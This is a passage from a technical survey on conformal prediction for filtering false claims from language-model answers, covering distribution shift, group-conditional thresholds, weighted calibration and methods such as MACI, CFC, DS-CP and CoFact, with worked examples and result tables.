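For their second stress test, Chen and colleagues kept the calibration set clean and replaced 0, 10, 25 or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. To make each false claim, gpt-5-nano altered a true one, then judged whether a model could plausibly have made that mistake. If not, it tried again.

For all three small scorer models, response factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. On MATH, it dropped quickly even at a 10% share, probably because a small change to a number is hard to spot. At very high targets, factuality could recover, but the filter then removed many more true claims.

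The fall is steep partly because the measure counts only answers with no false claims left. Replacing 10% of the claims in a ten-claim answer with false ones adds one false claim. If the filter catches each false claim with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it removes the false claim from 80% of these answers. Replacing 50% adds five false claims, and the filter catches all five in only 33% of answers.

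The researchers then also added false claims to the calibration set, at 10, 25 or 50%, while the test answers stayed at 25%. With 10% in calibration, factuality remained far below the target on FActScore. At 25% it returned to the target, but the non-empty rate dropped a lot, and even more on MATH. The five-claim example from the section on claim filtering shows why. Its conformal score was 0.64, the highest rating of a false claim. If a convincing false claim rated 0.88 replaces the true one rated 0.92, the score rises to 0.88. Enough increases like this raise the threshold above the ratings of most true claims. Calibration has restored the guarantee without making the scorer any better at telling true claims from false ones.

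A team that wanted to copy this remedy would need to know the share of false claims in advance. It would also have to deal with misleading documents, which the experiment leaves out because Chen and colleagues assume perfect retrieval. Every question came with a reference text that was meant to be sufficient: a Wikipedia page, an annotated passage or, for MATH, background notes by gpt-5-nano. The false claims were added to the answers, not to these texts, so a scorer could still find the contradiction. The injection rates are harsh, but the test is easier in this respect than a collection with a misleading document, where the same passage can cause a false claim and then raise its rating.

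### A change of temperature is enough

A team can break exchangeability without changing its queries, documents or model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only temperature and quantization, two settings that operators often change to suit users or save memory. Temperature flattens or sharpens the model's next-word probabilities, and quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

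The experiments tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. Three levels of precision and four temperatures gave 12 configurations. The table shows the models' average coverage at a 90% target when the deployed system ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5.

| Dataset | Same configuration in calibration | Average of the 11 others | Worst of the 11 others |
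|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

Changing the temperature after calibration can reduce the coverage of the answer sets. Suppose a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and at 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the third answer is correct, a cut-off of 0.10 keeps it at a temperature of 2 but drops it at 0.5. The order of the answers stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too, and a team that monitored only accuracy would miss the loss of coverage.

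The losses in coverage varied widely. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B's average coverage was 94.6% when the configurations differed, which is above the target. Another test on the same dataset fixed the deployed precision at 4 bits and averaged over the deployed temperatures. In that test, one model's coverage was 22% with the worst calibration choice. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations that predicted which mismatches would do harm. They conclude that temperature and quantization can each reduce coverage alone, but their averages don't establish this, because the mismatched calibration data still varied in both.

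Mixing calibration data from all 12 configurations still left coverage on MMLU-Pro at only 68.6%. The resulting threshold is valid for a system that switches among the configurations in the same proportions, but the system tested always used a single configuration. Calibrating each configuration separately and using the most cautious of the 12 thresholds restored average coverage on MMLU-Pro to about 92%, but the answer sets then contained between six and nine options on average, out of at most ten.

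The losses may differ in size in retrieval systems, since the audit covers small models choosing from fixed options. But the same mechanism affects any scorer that uses the generating model's word probabilities, and a higher temperature also makes repeated samples agree less. A separate entailment model would still give the same claim the same rating, although the generator might write different claims.

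### A general bound on the loss

Some protection remains if the new data are close to the calibration data. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance $d_{TV}(P,Q)$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose the calibration examples are independent draws from $P$ and the new query is an independent draw from $Q$. Once calibration has fixed $\hat q$, "the conformal score is at most $\hat q$" is a single event, and its probability can differ by at most $d_{TV}(P,Q)$ between the two distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) therefore gives

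$$P(\text{no false claim kept}) \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the share of obscure queries doubles from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.10. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the error rate can be at most 20%, compared with the true rate of 15% in the earlier example.

The bound of Barber and colleagues needs no independence. Let $Z$ be the whole sequence of $n$ calibration examples and the new one, and let $Z^{i}$ be the same sequence after the new example swaps places with the $i$-th. Then

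$$\text{coverage loss} \le \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(Z, Z^{i}).$$

For exchangeable data, every swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so the loss is zero. For independent data, each term is at most twice the distance between example $i$ and the new one, so this bound is up to twice as loose as the simpler one. It also applies to clustered data, but can be too loose to be useful. In the example with 11 incidents, a swap puts a mismatched query into a group of identical ones, so the swapped data can always be told apart from the original. Each distance is then 1, and the bound allows a loss of 99 points, although the true loss was about 7.

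Both bounds are hard to use because the team doesn't know the distance. Estimating it without knowing the two probability distributions is impractical, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. A team could train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones, and 60% accuracy on a balanced test would show that the distance is at least 0.20. But low accuracy would not show that the distance is small, since a better classifier might separate the queries more accurately.

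The distance between raw queries can also overstate the risk to the guarantee. If a new chat window adds "Hi" to every query, the old and new queries have no overlap and the distance is 1, even if the system ignores the greeting. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter bound that compares only the conformal scores, and that distance would be 0. But computing the new scores requires labels, and a team with enough new labels can recalibrate instead.

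The loss is added to $\alpha$, so it matters most when the target is strict. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a distance of 0.05 allows an error rate of up to 6%, six times the target. A team that can tolerate 10% errors and assumes a distance of at most 0.04 could calibrate at $\alpha = 0.06$. If the distance might be 0.10 or more, the bound can't guarantee an error rate of at most 10% at any positive $\alpha$.

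## Rare queries and thresholds for groups

A team can prepare for growth in queries about rare subjects, because it can decide in advance which subjects count as rare and measure errors on them separately. An overall average hides those errors. Suppose 90% of queries are about common subjects and 10% are about rare ones. After filtering, 94% of the common queries and 54% of the rare ones get a response with no false claim. Coverage is then

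$$0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.54 = 0.90 ,$$

which meets a 90% target exactly. If rare queries grow to half of the traffic, coverage drops to $0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5 \times 0.54 = 0.74$, although the system handles each kind of query just as it did before.

The single threshold is far too lenient for rare queries and stricter than necessary for common ones, where it deletes true claims that could be kept with a 90% target. Group-conditional methods loosen the threshold for common queries and tighten it for rare ones until coverage is at least 90% in both groups.

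### Why rare subjects are harder

Language models recall facts more accurately when their training text repeats them often. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) showed this using PopQA, a set of short factual questions, with each subject's popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. The models of that time did much worse on unpopular subjects, and increasing model size improved accuracy mainly on popular ones. Retrieval helped most on the unpopular subjects.

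A good document can now make up for much of what a small model doesn't know. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* includes a test on FActScore-Rare, which has 198 requests for biographies of lesser-known people. When Qwen3-4B had the person's Wikipedia page, its answers contained enough correct information roughly as often as those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The test used unfiltered answers, so it didn't measure coverage. But if a 4-billion-parameter model can do this well with the right page, the main risk for rare subjects is that the retriever won't find that page.

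That risk is probably higher for rare subjects. Dozens of pages mention a head of state, so the retriever can miss several and still find the answer, but a village mayor may appear in only one short article. The retriever may also return the page of a more famous person with the same name, and the model has too little information about the mayor to detect the error.

Calibration can't supply the missing evidence for queries where the retriever failed to find it. A claim filter can still reach a 90% target on these queries, but only by deleting most of what the model wrote.

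### Measured coverage by popularity

Several papers compare how conformal filters perform on better-known and lesser-known people, but in all of them the models wrote biographies without retrieval. Noh and colleagues applied Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold to the WikiBio dataset with a coverage target of 80%. Coverage was 85% for people with many Wikipedia page views, 84% for the middle group and 74% for those with few. This gap is much smaller than the one in the example above, but the filter kept only 2–3% of claims. Many responses were therefore probably empty, which would make the error rate among the rest higher than these figures suggest.

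For *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people. With a single threshold, coverage again varied with page views. Their own method held coverage close to the target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. These results are for a weak guarantee that allows up to three false claims per biography. The researchers chose it because their claim scores were only loosely related to truth, so meeting a stricter guarantee would have meant removing too many claims.

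Retrieval could narrow these gaps by giving the model the facts it lacks, or widen them if the retriever fails mostly on obscure people. The biography tests can't show which effect is larger.

### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to split the calibration set by group and compute a separate threshold for each group. A new query gets its own group's threshold. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The ranking argument works as before, with $n_k$, the number of labelled queries in group $k$, in place of $n$. It requires exchangeability only within each group.

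Feng and colleagues tested a conditional version of Conformal-RAG that treated PopQA and HotpotQA as one group each and divided the medical benchmark MedLFQA into its five component datasets. Factuality was close to the target in every medical group. Without retrieval, it fell slightly below some targets on one of them, LiveQA, but that dataset has only 100 questions, so the dip may be noise. Because PopQA was a single group, the results don't show whether coverage was lower for its least popular subjects.

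MACI, the filter from Noh and colleagues that multiplies claim ratings together, also calibrates each group separately. Here are their results on WikiBio at the 80% target.

| Wikipedia page views | Coverage, single threshold | Claims kept, single threshold | Claims kept, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 3% | 36% |
| Medium | 84% | 2% | 46% |
| High | 85% | 2% | 51% |

In a separate comparison at a 90% target, MACI's coverage was 91%, 90% and 90% for the low, medium and high groups.

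Separate thresholds alone would not raise the share of claims kept from 2% to 51%, so most of the increase must come from MACI's better scores, which combine ratings from three large language models. The last column shows the drawback of equal coverage, which is that biographies of little-viewed people keep about a third of their claims, while those of much-viewed people keep half.

A group threshold also requires the system to identify each query's group when the query arrives. For public figures, it could look up page views, while a company assistant might count how many internal documents mention the subject. If a classifier assigns the groups, the guarantee applies to the groups it assigns, provided the same classifier also sorted the calibration queries. Queries about rare subjects that the classifier marks as common get no guarantee of their own.

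### Groups that overlap

A query can be about a rare subject and also about medicine. If each combination of attributes needs its own group and threshold, ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 groups. Cherian and colleagues avoid this by making the threshold a function of the query. They represent each query as a list of features $\Phi(x)$, such as a 1 or 0 for membership in each group, and set the threshold to $g(x) = \Phi(x)^\top \beta$.

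Quantile regression chooses the weights $\beta$. If $r$ is a query's conformal score minus its threshold, the regression minimises the average of the "pinball" loss:

$$\ell_\alpha(r) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ -\alpha\, r & \text{if } r < 0 . \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$, a conformal score 0.1 above the threshold adds 0.09 to the total loss, and one 0.1 below it adds 0.01. The total loss is lowest when about one score in ten lies above the threshold, which is the error rate the user asked for. Because each group has its own weight, the same proportion holds in every group.

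An ordinary regression would fit the calibration queries slightly better than the new one. The method therefore adds the new query to the data with a trial score $s$ and refits to get $g_s$. The threshold is the largest trial score that the refitted function still covers:

$$\hat\tau(x_{n+1}) = \sup\{ s : s \le g_s(x_{n+1}) \} .$$

This gives the new query the same role in the fit as the calibration queries, as the exchangeability argument requires. With a small random adjustment to the threshold, the result is

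$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ f(X_{n+1}) \big( \mathbf{1}\{\text{no false claim kept}\} - (1-\alpha) \big) \Big] = 0$$

for every function $f$ that is a weighted sum of the features. If $f$ is 1 for rare queries and 0 for all others, the equation means that coverage among rare queries is exactly $1-\alpha$.

If the only feature is a constant, the same equation gives the ordinary marginal guarantee. If $f$ could be any function, it would guarantee $1-\alpha$ for every individual query, which the impossibility result from the opening section rules out for any useful method without assumptions about the data. A finite list of features falls between these two cases, and the guarantee applies only to the features on the list. If the list includes "rare" and "medical" but not their combination, coverage could be 90% for rare queries and 90% for medical ones but only 70% for queries that are both.

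### Learned scores and variable error levels

Stricter thresholds for hard groups remove more content, and Cherian and colleagues offer two ways to recover some of it. The first is to train the claim score. They combine four existing scores, including agreement among samples and the model's own rating, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. Gradient descent is feasible because the threshold is the solution to a small system of linear equations, so they can compute how it changes with the weights. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a 90% target, the learned score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement alone.

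Training also has to account for the groups. In a simulation, a score trained with only the average guarantee as a constraint sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals, but coverage was extremely poor on the noisiest data.

The other way is to let the error level vary with the query. The team fixes how much of each answer it wants to keep, say 70%, and uses separate data to learn the error level $\alpha(x)$ that this requires. The system then shows the resulting probability with the answer. For any group $G$ and any range $I$ of error levels included in the features,

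$$P(\text{no false claim kept} \mid \alpha(X) \in I,\, X \in G) = \mathbb{E}[\,1-\alpha(X) \mid \alpha(X) \in I,\, X \in G\,] .$$

If the system assigns probabilities between 70% and 80% to its responses to a set of similar queries, then between 70% and 80% of those responses contain no false claim.

On the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% level removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% level kept nearly all of it. A doctor who will check the answer may prefer the fuller version, but a patient may not realise that it has more than a one-in-three chance of containing an error.

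Noh and colleagues consider variable levels unsuitable for high-stakes uses. When they adjusted this method to keep about as many WikiBio claims as MACI, its coverage was 72%, compared with 90% for MACI. The lower coverage doesn't violate the method's guarantee, because its stated probabilities were also lower. With the level fixed at an 80% target, coverage was 79% for people with few page views and 81% for those with many, and the method kept 18–20% of claims.

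### Correcting the worst group first

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested overlapping groups on a larger scale. They used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to generate biographies of 8,541 people who appear in Natural Questions. They formed 77 groups from attributes such as sex, nationality and the number of properties listed for the person in Wikidata, a public database. The number of properties is a rough measure of how well documented someone is.

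One of their methods starts with a single threshold and repairs it step by step. At each step it finds the group with the largest squared coverage error weighted by group size, and gives that group's members a threshold calibrated on the group alone. It stops when the repairs no longer help. The weighting puts small groups at a disadvantage. A group with 2% of the queries and a 20-point shortfall has the same priority as one with half the queries and a 4-point shortfall. The method uses the same calibration data to choose which group to repair and to set its new threshold, so the ranking proof no longer applies exactly.

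Their other method is a quantile regression that uses the groups as features but omits the trial score for the new query. At a 90% target, coverage for people with few Wikidata properties was off by 5.6 percentage points for Llama and 6.6 for Mistral when the regression left out the groups. Including them reduced these errors to 1.7 and 1.2 points. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, since each test set had only about 1,700 people. The five groups most harmed by the change lost about one point of accuracy on average.

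The number of facts kept per biography hardly changed overall, so in this test the group thresholds mostly kept more facts for some groups and fewer for others. Because these models are old and wrote from memory, the result is better evidence for the calibration method than for the size of the gap in a current retrieval system.

### Difficulty instead of popularity

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, use direct signs of difficulty instead of popularity, which is only a proxy for it. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), returns a set of sampled answers that should contain at least one correct one. It uses the regression with a trial score to set the threshold on a verifier's rating. On TriviaQA, they marked about 7.5% of questions as hard because the sampled answers disagreed widely or the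 verifier rated one of them very poorly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the threshold varied smoothly with the average rating, and they measured coverage in five bands of difficulty.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an 80% target on TriviaQA and a 95% target on GSM8K.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Worst group | Answers per set | GSM8K: coverage | Worst group | Answers per set |
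|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of top answers | 81.6% | 69.7% | 1.75 | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Single threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.69 | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| CFC, full set | 80.1% | 76.3% | 1.72 | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |
| CFC, shortened set | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |

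The full-set version also includes a small safety margin. Adapting the threshold to difficulty raised coverage in the worst TriviaQA group by 11 points and made the sets slightly larger. On these two datasets, a learned threshold without the conformal correction did almost equally well, so the correction's main contribution here is the proof. Ye and colleagues credit the correction with an important part of the gain, and it did help in their simulations.

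Coverage in the worst group still fell short of both targets. On TriviaQA, this is probably because no sampled answer was correct for about a quarter of the hard questions, which would explain why the shortfall nearly disappears at targets of 75% and below. On GSM8K, the guarantee covers smooth weightings of the difficulty score, not each of the five bands separately. Returning only the top answer did surprisingly well on GSM8K. CFC's full set contained more than four of the five candidates but improved coverage in the worst group by only two points.

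### What small groups cost

Each group with its own threshold needs its own labelled queries, at least nine for a 90% target. With nine to eighteen queries, the threshold is the highest conformal score in the group. With eighteen, the expected coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%, so the filter deletes more than the target requires.

Coverage also varies more from sample to sample when the samples are small. If the scores are independent and have no ties, true coverage at a 90% target has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points with nine labelled queries, three with 99 and one with 999. With nine queries, true coverage has a $0.8^9$, or 13%, chance of being below 80%.

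A random sample contains few of the rarest queries. In the biographies from Cherian and colleagues, people with fewer than 100 page views in a month made up 1.5% of the data. At that rate, a calibration set of 5,890 would contain about 88 of them, but a set of 500 would contain only seven or eight. If each group has its own threshold, a team can label extra queries from the rare group, because each threshold uses only its own group's data. The team must still draw the extra queries at random within the group, and it can't pool the enlarged sample with the rest to set a single threshold for ordinary traffic.

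Classification with many rare classes has a worse version of this problem. Suppose an app identifies plants from photographs and aims for 90% coverage of every species. A species with only five labelled photographs has too few for a finite threshold, so the app must include its name in every answer. With 300 such species, every answer contains at least 300 names, whatever the photograph shows. In a claim filter, a tiny group affects only its own queries, which get empty responses. Noh and colleagues cite work that reduces the problem in classification by clustering classes and calibrating each cluster as one group. For a retrieval system, this would mean merging small groups with similar conformal scores, and the guarantee would then hold only on average over each merged group.

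### Changes between groups and within them

Once every group has its own valid threshold, the proportions of the groups no longer matter. Let $s_k$ be the share of queries in group $k$ and $c_k$ the coverage there. If every $c_k$ is at least $1-\alpha$, then

$$\sum_k s_k\, c_k \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) \sum_k s_k = 1-\alpha$$

for any shares at all. In the opening example, rare queries could grow from 10% to half of the traffic, or to all of it, and coverage would stay at 90% or above. The team doesn't have to predict the new mix or even notice that it has changed.

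Users would still notice a loss of content. MACI keeps 51% of claims in the high group and 36% in the low group, so the same growth in the low group, from 10% to half of queries, would reduce the average share of claims kept from 49.5% to 43.5%.

Group thresholds don't protect against changes within a group. Suppose 80% of rare queries concern people with a short article and 20% concern people with none. Coverage is 95% for those with an article and 70% for those without, so coverage for the whole group is 90%. If people without an article become 60% of the rare queries, the group's coverage falls to 80%, even if its share of the traffic stays the same. The group's threshold also becomes outdated if the system starts to make more errors on the same queries.

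Noh and colleagues created such a change by calibrating MACI on the easier questions in MedLFQA and testing it on the harder ones. At an 80% target, coverage was 68%, 65% and 77% in the groups with low, medium and high risk of false claims. Dividing the groups further by difficulty would have turned part of this shift into a change in the groups' proportions, which is harmless, but each division leaves fewer labelled queries for setting each threshold.

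## Corrections for a changed query distribution

Group thresholds remain valid under any new mix of groups, but many changes don't follow groups that a team defined in advance. Employees may start to ask longer questions, or questions that combine two topics. If such a change is only a covariate shift, the team can reweight its calibration queries to match the new mix. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues derive the weights in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*.

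### Reweighting the calibration queries

The weight of a query $x$ is its density ratio $w(x)$, how common it is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. To see why this is the right weight, suppose the team has all $n+1$ queries and their conformal scores but does not know which query is new. Under exchangeability, each is the new one with probability $1/(n+1)$. Under a covariate shift, queries of a kind that has become more common are more likely to be the new one.

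If query $i$ is the new one, the probability of the whole collection is the product of the old probabilities of all $n+1$ queries, times $w(x_i)$, because one query came from the new distribution. The product is the same for every $i$, so only the last factor matters:

$$P(\text{query } i \text{ is the new one}) = p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_{n+1})} .$$

The new conformal score therefore equals $r_i$ with probability $p_i$. If the scores at or below a threshold carry at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight, the new score is at or below that threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

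The new query's conformal score is unknown, so the method places its weight $p_{n+1}$ on an infinite score. Replacing the real score with infinity can only raise the threshold, so a real score that was at or below the threshold remains so. The threshold does not change if the real score was already above it. With equal weights, the rule is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose a calibration set has 180 common and 20 rare queries, and the two kinds now arrive equally often. Each common query gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.556$ and each rare one gets $0.5/0.1 = 5$, so each kind has a total weight of 100. If the new query is rare, its weight brings the total to 205, and a 90% target allows 20.5 of that to lie above the threshold. The new query's score is treated as infinite, so it uses 5 of the 20.5. The remaining 15.5 allows at most three rare calibration queries to have conformal scores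 above the threshold. If the new query is common, its infinite score uses only 0.556, and the threshold can be slightly lower.

The result is less stable than an ordinary threshold from 200 queries, because 20 of them carry half the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} = \frac{200^2}{180 \times 0.556^2 + 20 \times 5^2} \approx 72 .$$

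With 72 queries instead of 200, the standard deviation of true coverage across calibration samples rises from about 2.1 to 3.5 percentage points. If all new queries were rare, the effective sample would be the 20 rare calibration queries.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on aircraft-wing noise measurements, which they resampled to create a shift, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted data, and weighted ones covered 90.8%. The weighted coverage varied more between trials, by about as much as expected from the effective sample size.

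The 90% guarantee is still an average over the new mix, so most of the errors could fall on rare queries. With only two kinds of query, a separate threshold for each would be better, since 20 rare queries are enough to set one. Weighting is more useful when the change is gradual, as with query length.

### Queries unlike anything in the calibration set

The threshold is infinite whenever the new query's own weight exceeds a share $\alpha$ of the total. If the calibration weights add up to 200 and $\alpha = 0.10$, this happens when $w(x)$ is above 22.2. Suppose questions about a new benefit made up 0.1% of the old traffic and make up 3% of the new traffic, so their density ratio is 30. A calibration set of 200 queries would probably contain none of them, and its weights would add up to about 194. A new query about the benefit would then have a share of $30/224$, or 13%, so the claim filter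 would delete every claim.

If a kind of query never occurred in the old traffic, its density ratio is infinite. More calibration data from that traffic would not help, because the labels contain no information about how the system performs on such queries. Only an empty answer is certain to contain no false claim.

### Estimating the weights from text

In practice the team has to estimate the density ratio, which it can do by training a classifier to distinguish new queries from old ones and using the odds as the weight. With equal numbers of each, a query to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. This takes no new labels. On the wing data, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage, as good as with the true weights, but those data had only five input variables. One of the two classifiers sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies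 an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99.

Text is much harder, because almost every query is unique and a flexible classifier may separate old from new almost perfectly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, propose a method for this case, called DS-CP:

1. An embedding model turns every calibration query, and a batch of unlabelled new queries, into vectors that place similar meanings close together.
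2. A classifier learns to tell the two sets of vectors apart, and its odds give each calibration query a weight $\hat w_i$.
3. A fixed weight $\lambda$ on the infinite score replaces the new query's own weight. The default is the largest $\hat w_i$.
4. The weighted conformal scores give one threshold for the whole batch.

The third step prevents a single unusual query from producing an infinite threshold. In the example with 180 common and 20 rare queries, $\lambda$ is 5 and the infinite score gets 2.4% of the total weight, however unusual the new query is. The method becomes more conservative as the effective sample shrinks. Lin and colleagues prove that the infinite score's share of the weight lies between $1/(n_{\text{eff}}+1)$ and $1/(\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}+1)$. At a 90% target, the threshold is always finite if the effective sample is at least 81 and always infinite if it is below 9.

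The price of the fixed weight is the exact guarantee. Let $\mathbf S$ be the sequence of all conformal scores and $\mathbf S^i$ the same sequence after the new score swaps places with the $i$-th. With $\pi_i$ for the normalised weight of calibration query $i$, the bound is

$$P(\text{covered}) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i\, d_{TV}(\mathbf S^i, \mathbf S)\big],$$

where the distance is computed with the weights held fixed. This is the swapping argument of Barber and colleagues, extended to weights estimated from data. The loss is small if the calibration queries with large weights have conformal scores like those of the new queries, but a team can't compute it without labels for the new queries. A simpler version of the bound compares queries one by one. It allows a loss even when nothing has shifted, because an easy query and a hard one have different score distributions.

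Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on MMLU, using multiple-choice exam questions with six options each. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, using 16 open models such as Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. With ordinary calibration and a 90% target, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model and made the answer sets modestly larger. It helped most on the pairs with the worst shortfalls, though some pairs stayed below 90%. Lin and colleagues compared DS-CP only with ordinary conformal prediction, so whether it outperforms simpler weighting is unknown.

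These results may not carry over to retrieval-augmented generation. In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is always among the options, so lowering the cut-off far enough always includes it. The conformal score in such a test also depends only on the question and the model, whereas in a retrieval system it also depends on what the retriever finds, which an embedding of the question doesn't capture. Two questions about village mayors may have nearly identical embeddings even though one mayor has a page in the collection and the other has none. If questions about mayors without pages become more common, the classifier may not detect the change. Adding retrieval scores to the embedding could help, but Lin and colleagues did not test open-ended answers.

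### Updating the weights as queries arrive

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to claim filtering when queries arrive one at a time from a changing mix. It keeps several simple models of the density ratio, each restarting after a different number of steps (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Models that restart sooner react faster but are less stable. After each query, the system combines the models according to their past performance, reweights the calibration set and computes a new threshold, placing the new query's weight on an infinite score. The system needs no labels after calibration.

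The guarantee applies to the error rate averaged over all queries so far. The gap between this average and $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero as queries and calibration examples accumulate, provided the mix of queries doesn't change too fast. The proof assumes that the density ratio is bounded and that a logistic model of the chosen features can represent it exactly. The paper states a faster convergence rate than its proof supports, so the theorem is better evidence that the gap shrinks than of how quickly it does.

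Hu and colleagues used medical answers (MedLFQA) and short biographies (WikiData) that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote without retrieval. They simulated shifts over 2,000 queries, with MedLFQA moving towards longer answers and WikiData towards people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer views. The table gives the results for a gradual shift and a 90% target.

| Method | MedLFQA: response factuality | Claims kept | WikiData: response factuality | Claims kept |
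|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Group-conditional threshold | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| Fixed weights from the first 500 queries | 81.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Fixed weights from all test queries | 84.9% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

On medical questions, CoFact recovered almost the whole shortfall, but the filter kept a fifth fewer claims. WikiData more closely matches a growth in long-tail queries, and there the single threshold fell only 1.6 points short. Fixed weights did almost as well as CoFact, although they used all the test queries in advance, which is unrealistic. On medical questions, fixed weights reached only 85.9% even when the mix changed once and then stayed constant, while CoFact reached 90.4%, so CoFact's advantage can't come only from adapting to continuing changes in the mix.

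The group-conditional result on WikiData is surprising because the method, from Cherian and colleagues, held coverage close to its target at every level of popularity in their own tests. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from the setup of this baseline.

CoFact was also tested on real changes in traffic, using 1,450 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. The earlier half was used for calibration and the later half for testing. CoFact was below the target for the first 50 queries, because it had seen too few new ones to estimate the weights, and came close to the target after about 150. The single threshold stayed below the target throughout. A team that adopts such a method can therefore expect it to miss the target just after a change, before anyone has noticed the change.

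The size of the calibration set affected the share of claims kept more than it affected factuality. Under the gradual shift, when the filter was calibrated on about 240 labelled medical questions instead of half the dataset, response factuality was 92.0%, but the filter kept 61.3% of claims instead of 71.5%.

### A limit for the worst case

A team may prefer not to estimate weights at all. Suppose it can assume that no type of query becomes more than $B$ times as common as it was in calibration. The threshold is fixed and the chance of an error on each query is unchanged, so the new error rate is the old one with each query's contribution multiplied by its density ratio:

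$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{error}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{error}\}\big] \le B\,P_{\text{old}}(\text{error}) \le B\alpha .$$

With $B = 5$ and a goal of at most 10% errors, the team has to calibrate at $\alpha = 0.02$, which takes at least 49 labelled queries instead of 9. Calibrating for this 98% target can also remove a lot of content, since the multi-hop filter of Rehman and Yeh already deleted most claims at a 95% target.

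The limit equals the true error rate only if all the errors fall on the queries whose share of traffic grows the most. For the system that errs on 5% of everyday queries and 55% of obscure ones, an increase in obscure queries from 10% to 50% of traffic makes $B$ 5 and the limit 50%, while the true error rate rises from 10% to 30%.

The total-variation bound adds the distance between the two distributions to $\alpha$ and suits different shifts from the ratio bound. In this example the distance is 0.40, so a filter calibrated at 2% would have a limit of 42%, compared with 10% from the ratio. If instead a small topic grows from 0.1% to 3% of traffic, $B$ is 30 and the ratio gives no useful limit at $\alpha = 0.10$, but the distance is only 0.029, so the total-variation limit is 12.9%. C-RAG's bound, based on the Hellinger distance, is another option for average losses.

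The choice of $B$ is the weak point. The team can use a query log to measure how much each known topic has grown, but the assumption has to hold for every kind of query, including ones the team hasn't thought to count. No finite $B$ works for kinds of queries that calibration never covered, but the team can allow for these separately. If they make up at most 3% of traffic, they add at most 3 percentage points to the error rate.

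### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

All of these corrections fail if the system itself starts to make more mistakes on the same queries. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about what has changed, but they need to know after each answer whether it was wrong. Their method keeps a working error level $\alpha_t$, computes the threshold from it and then updates it:

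$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

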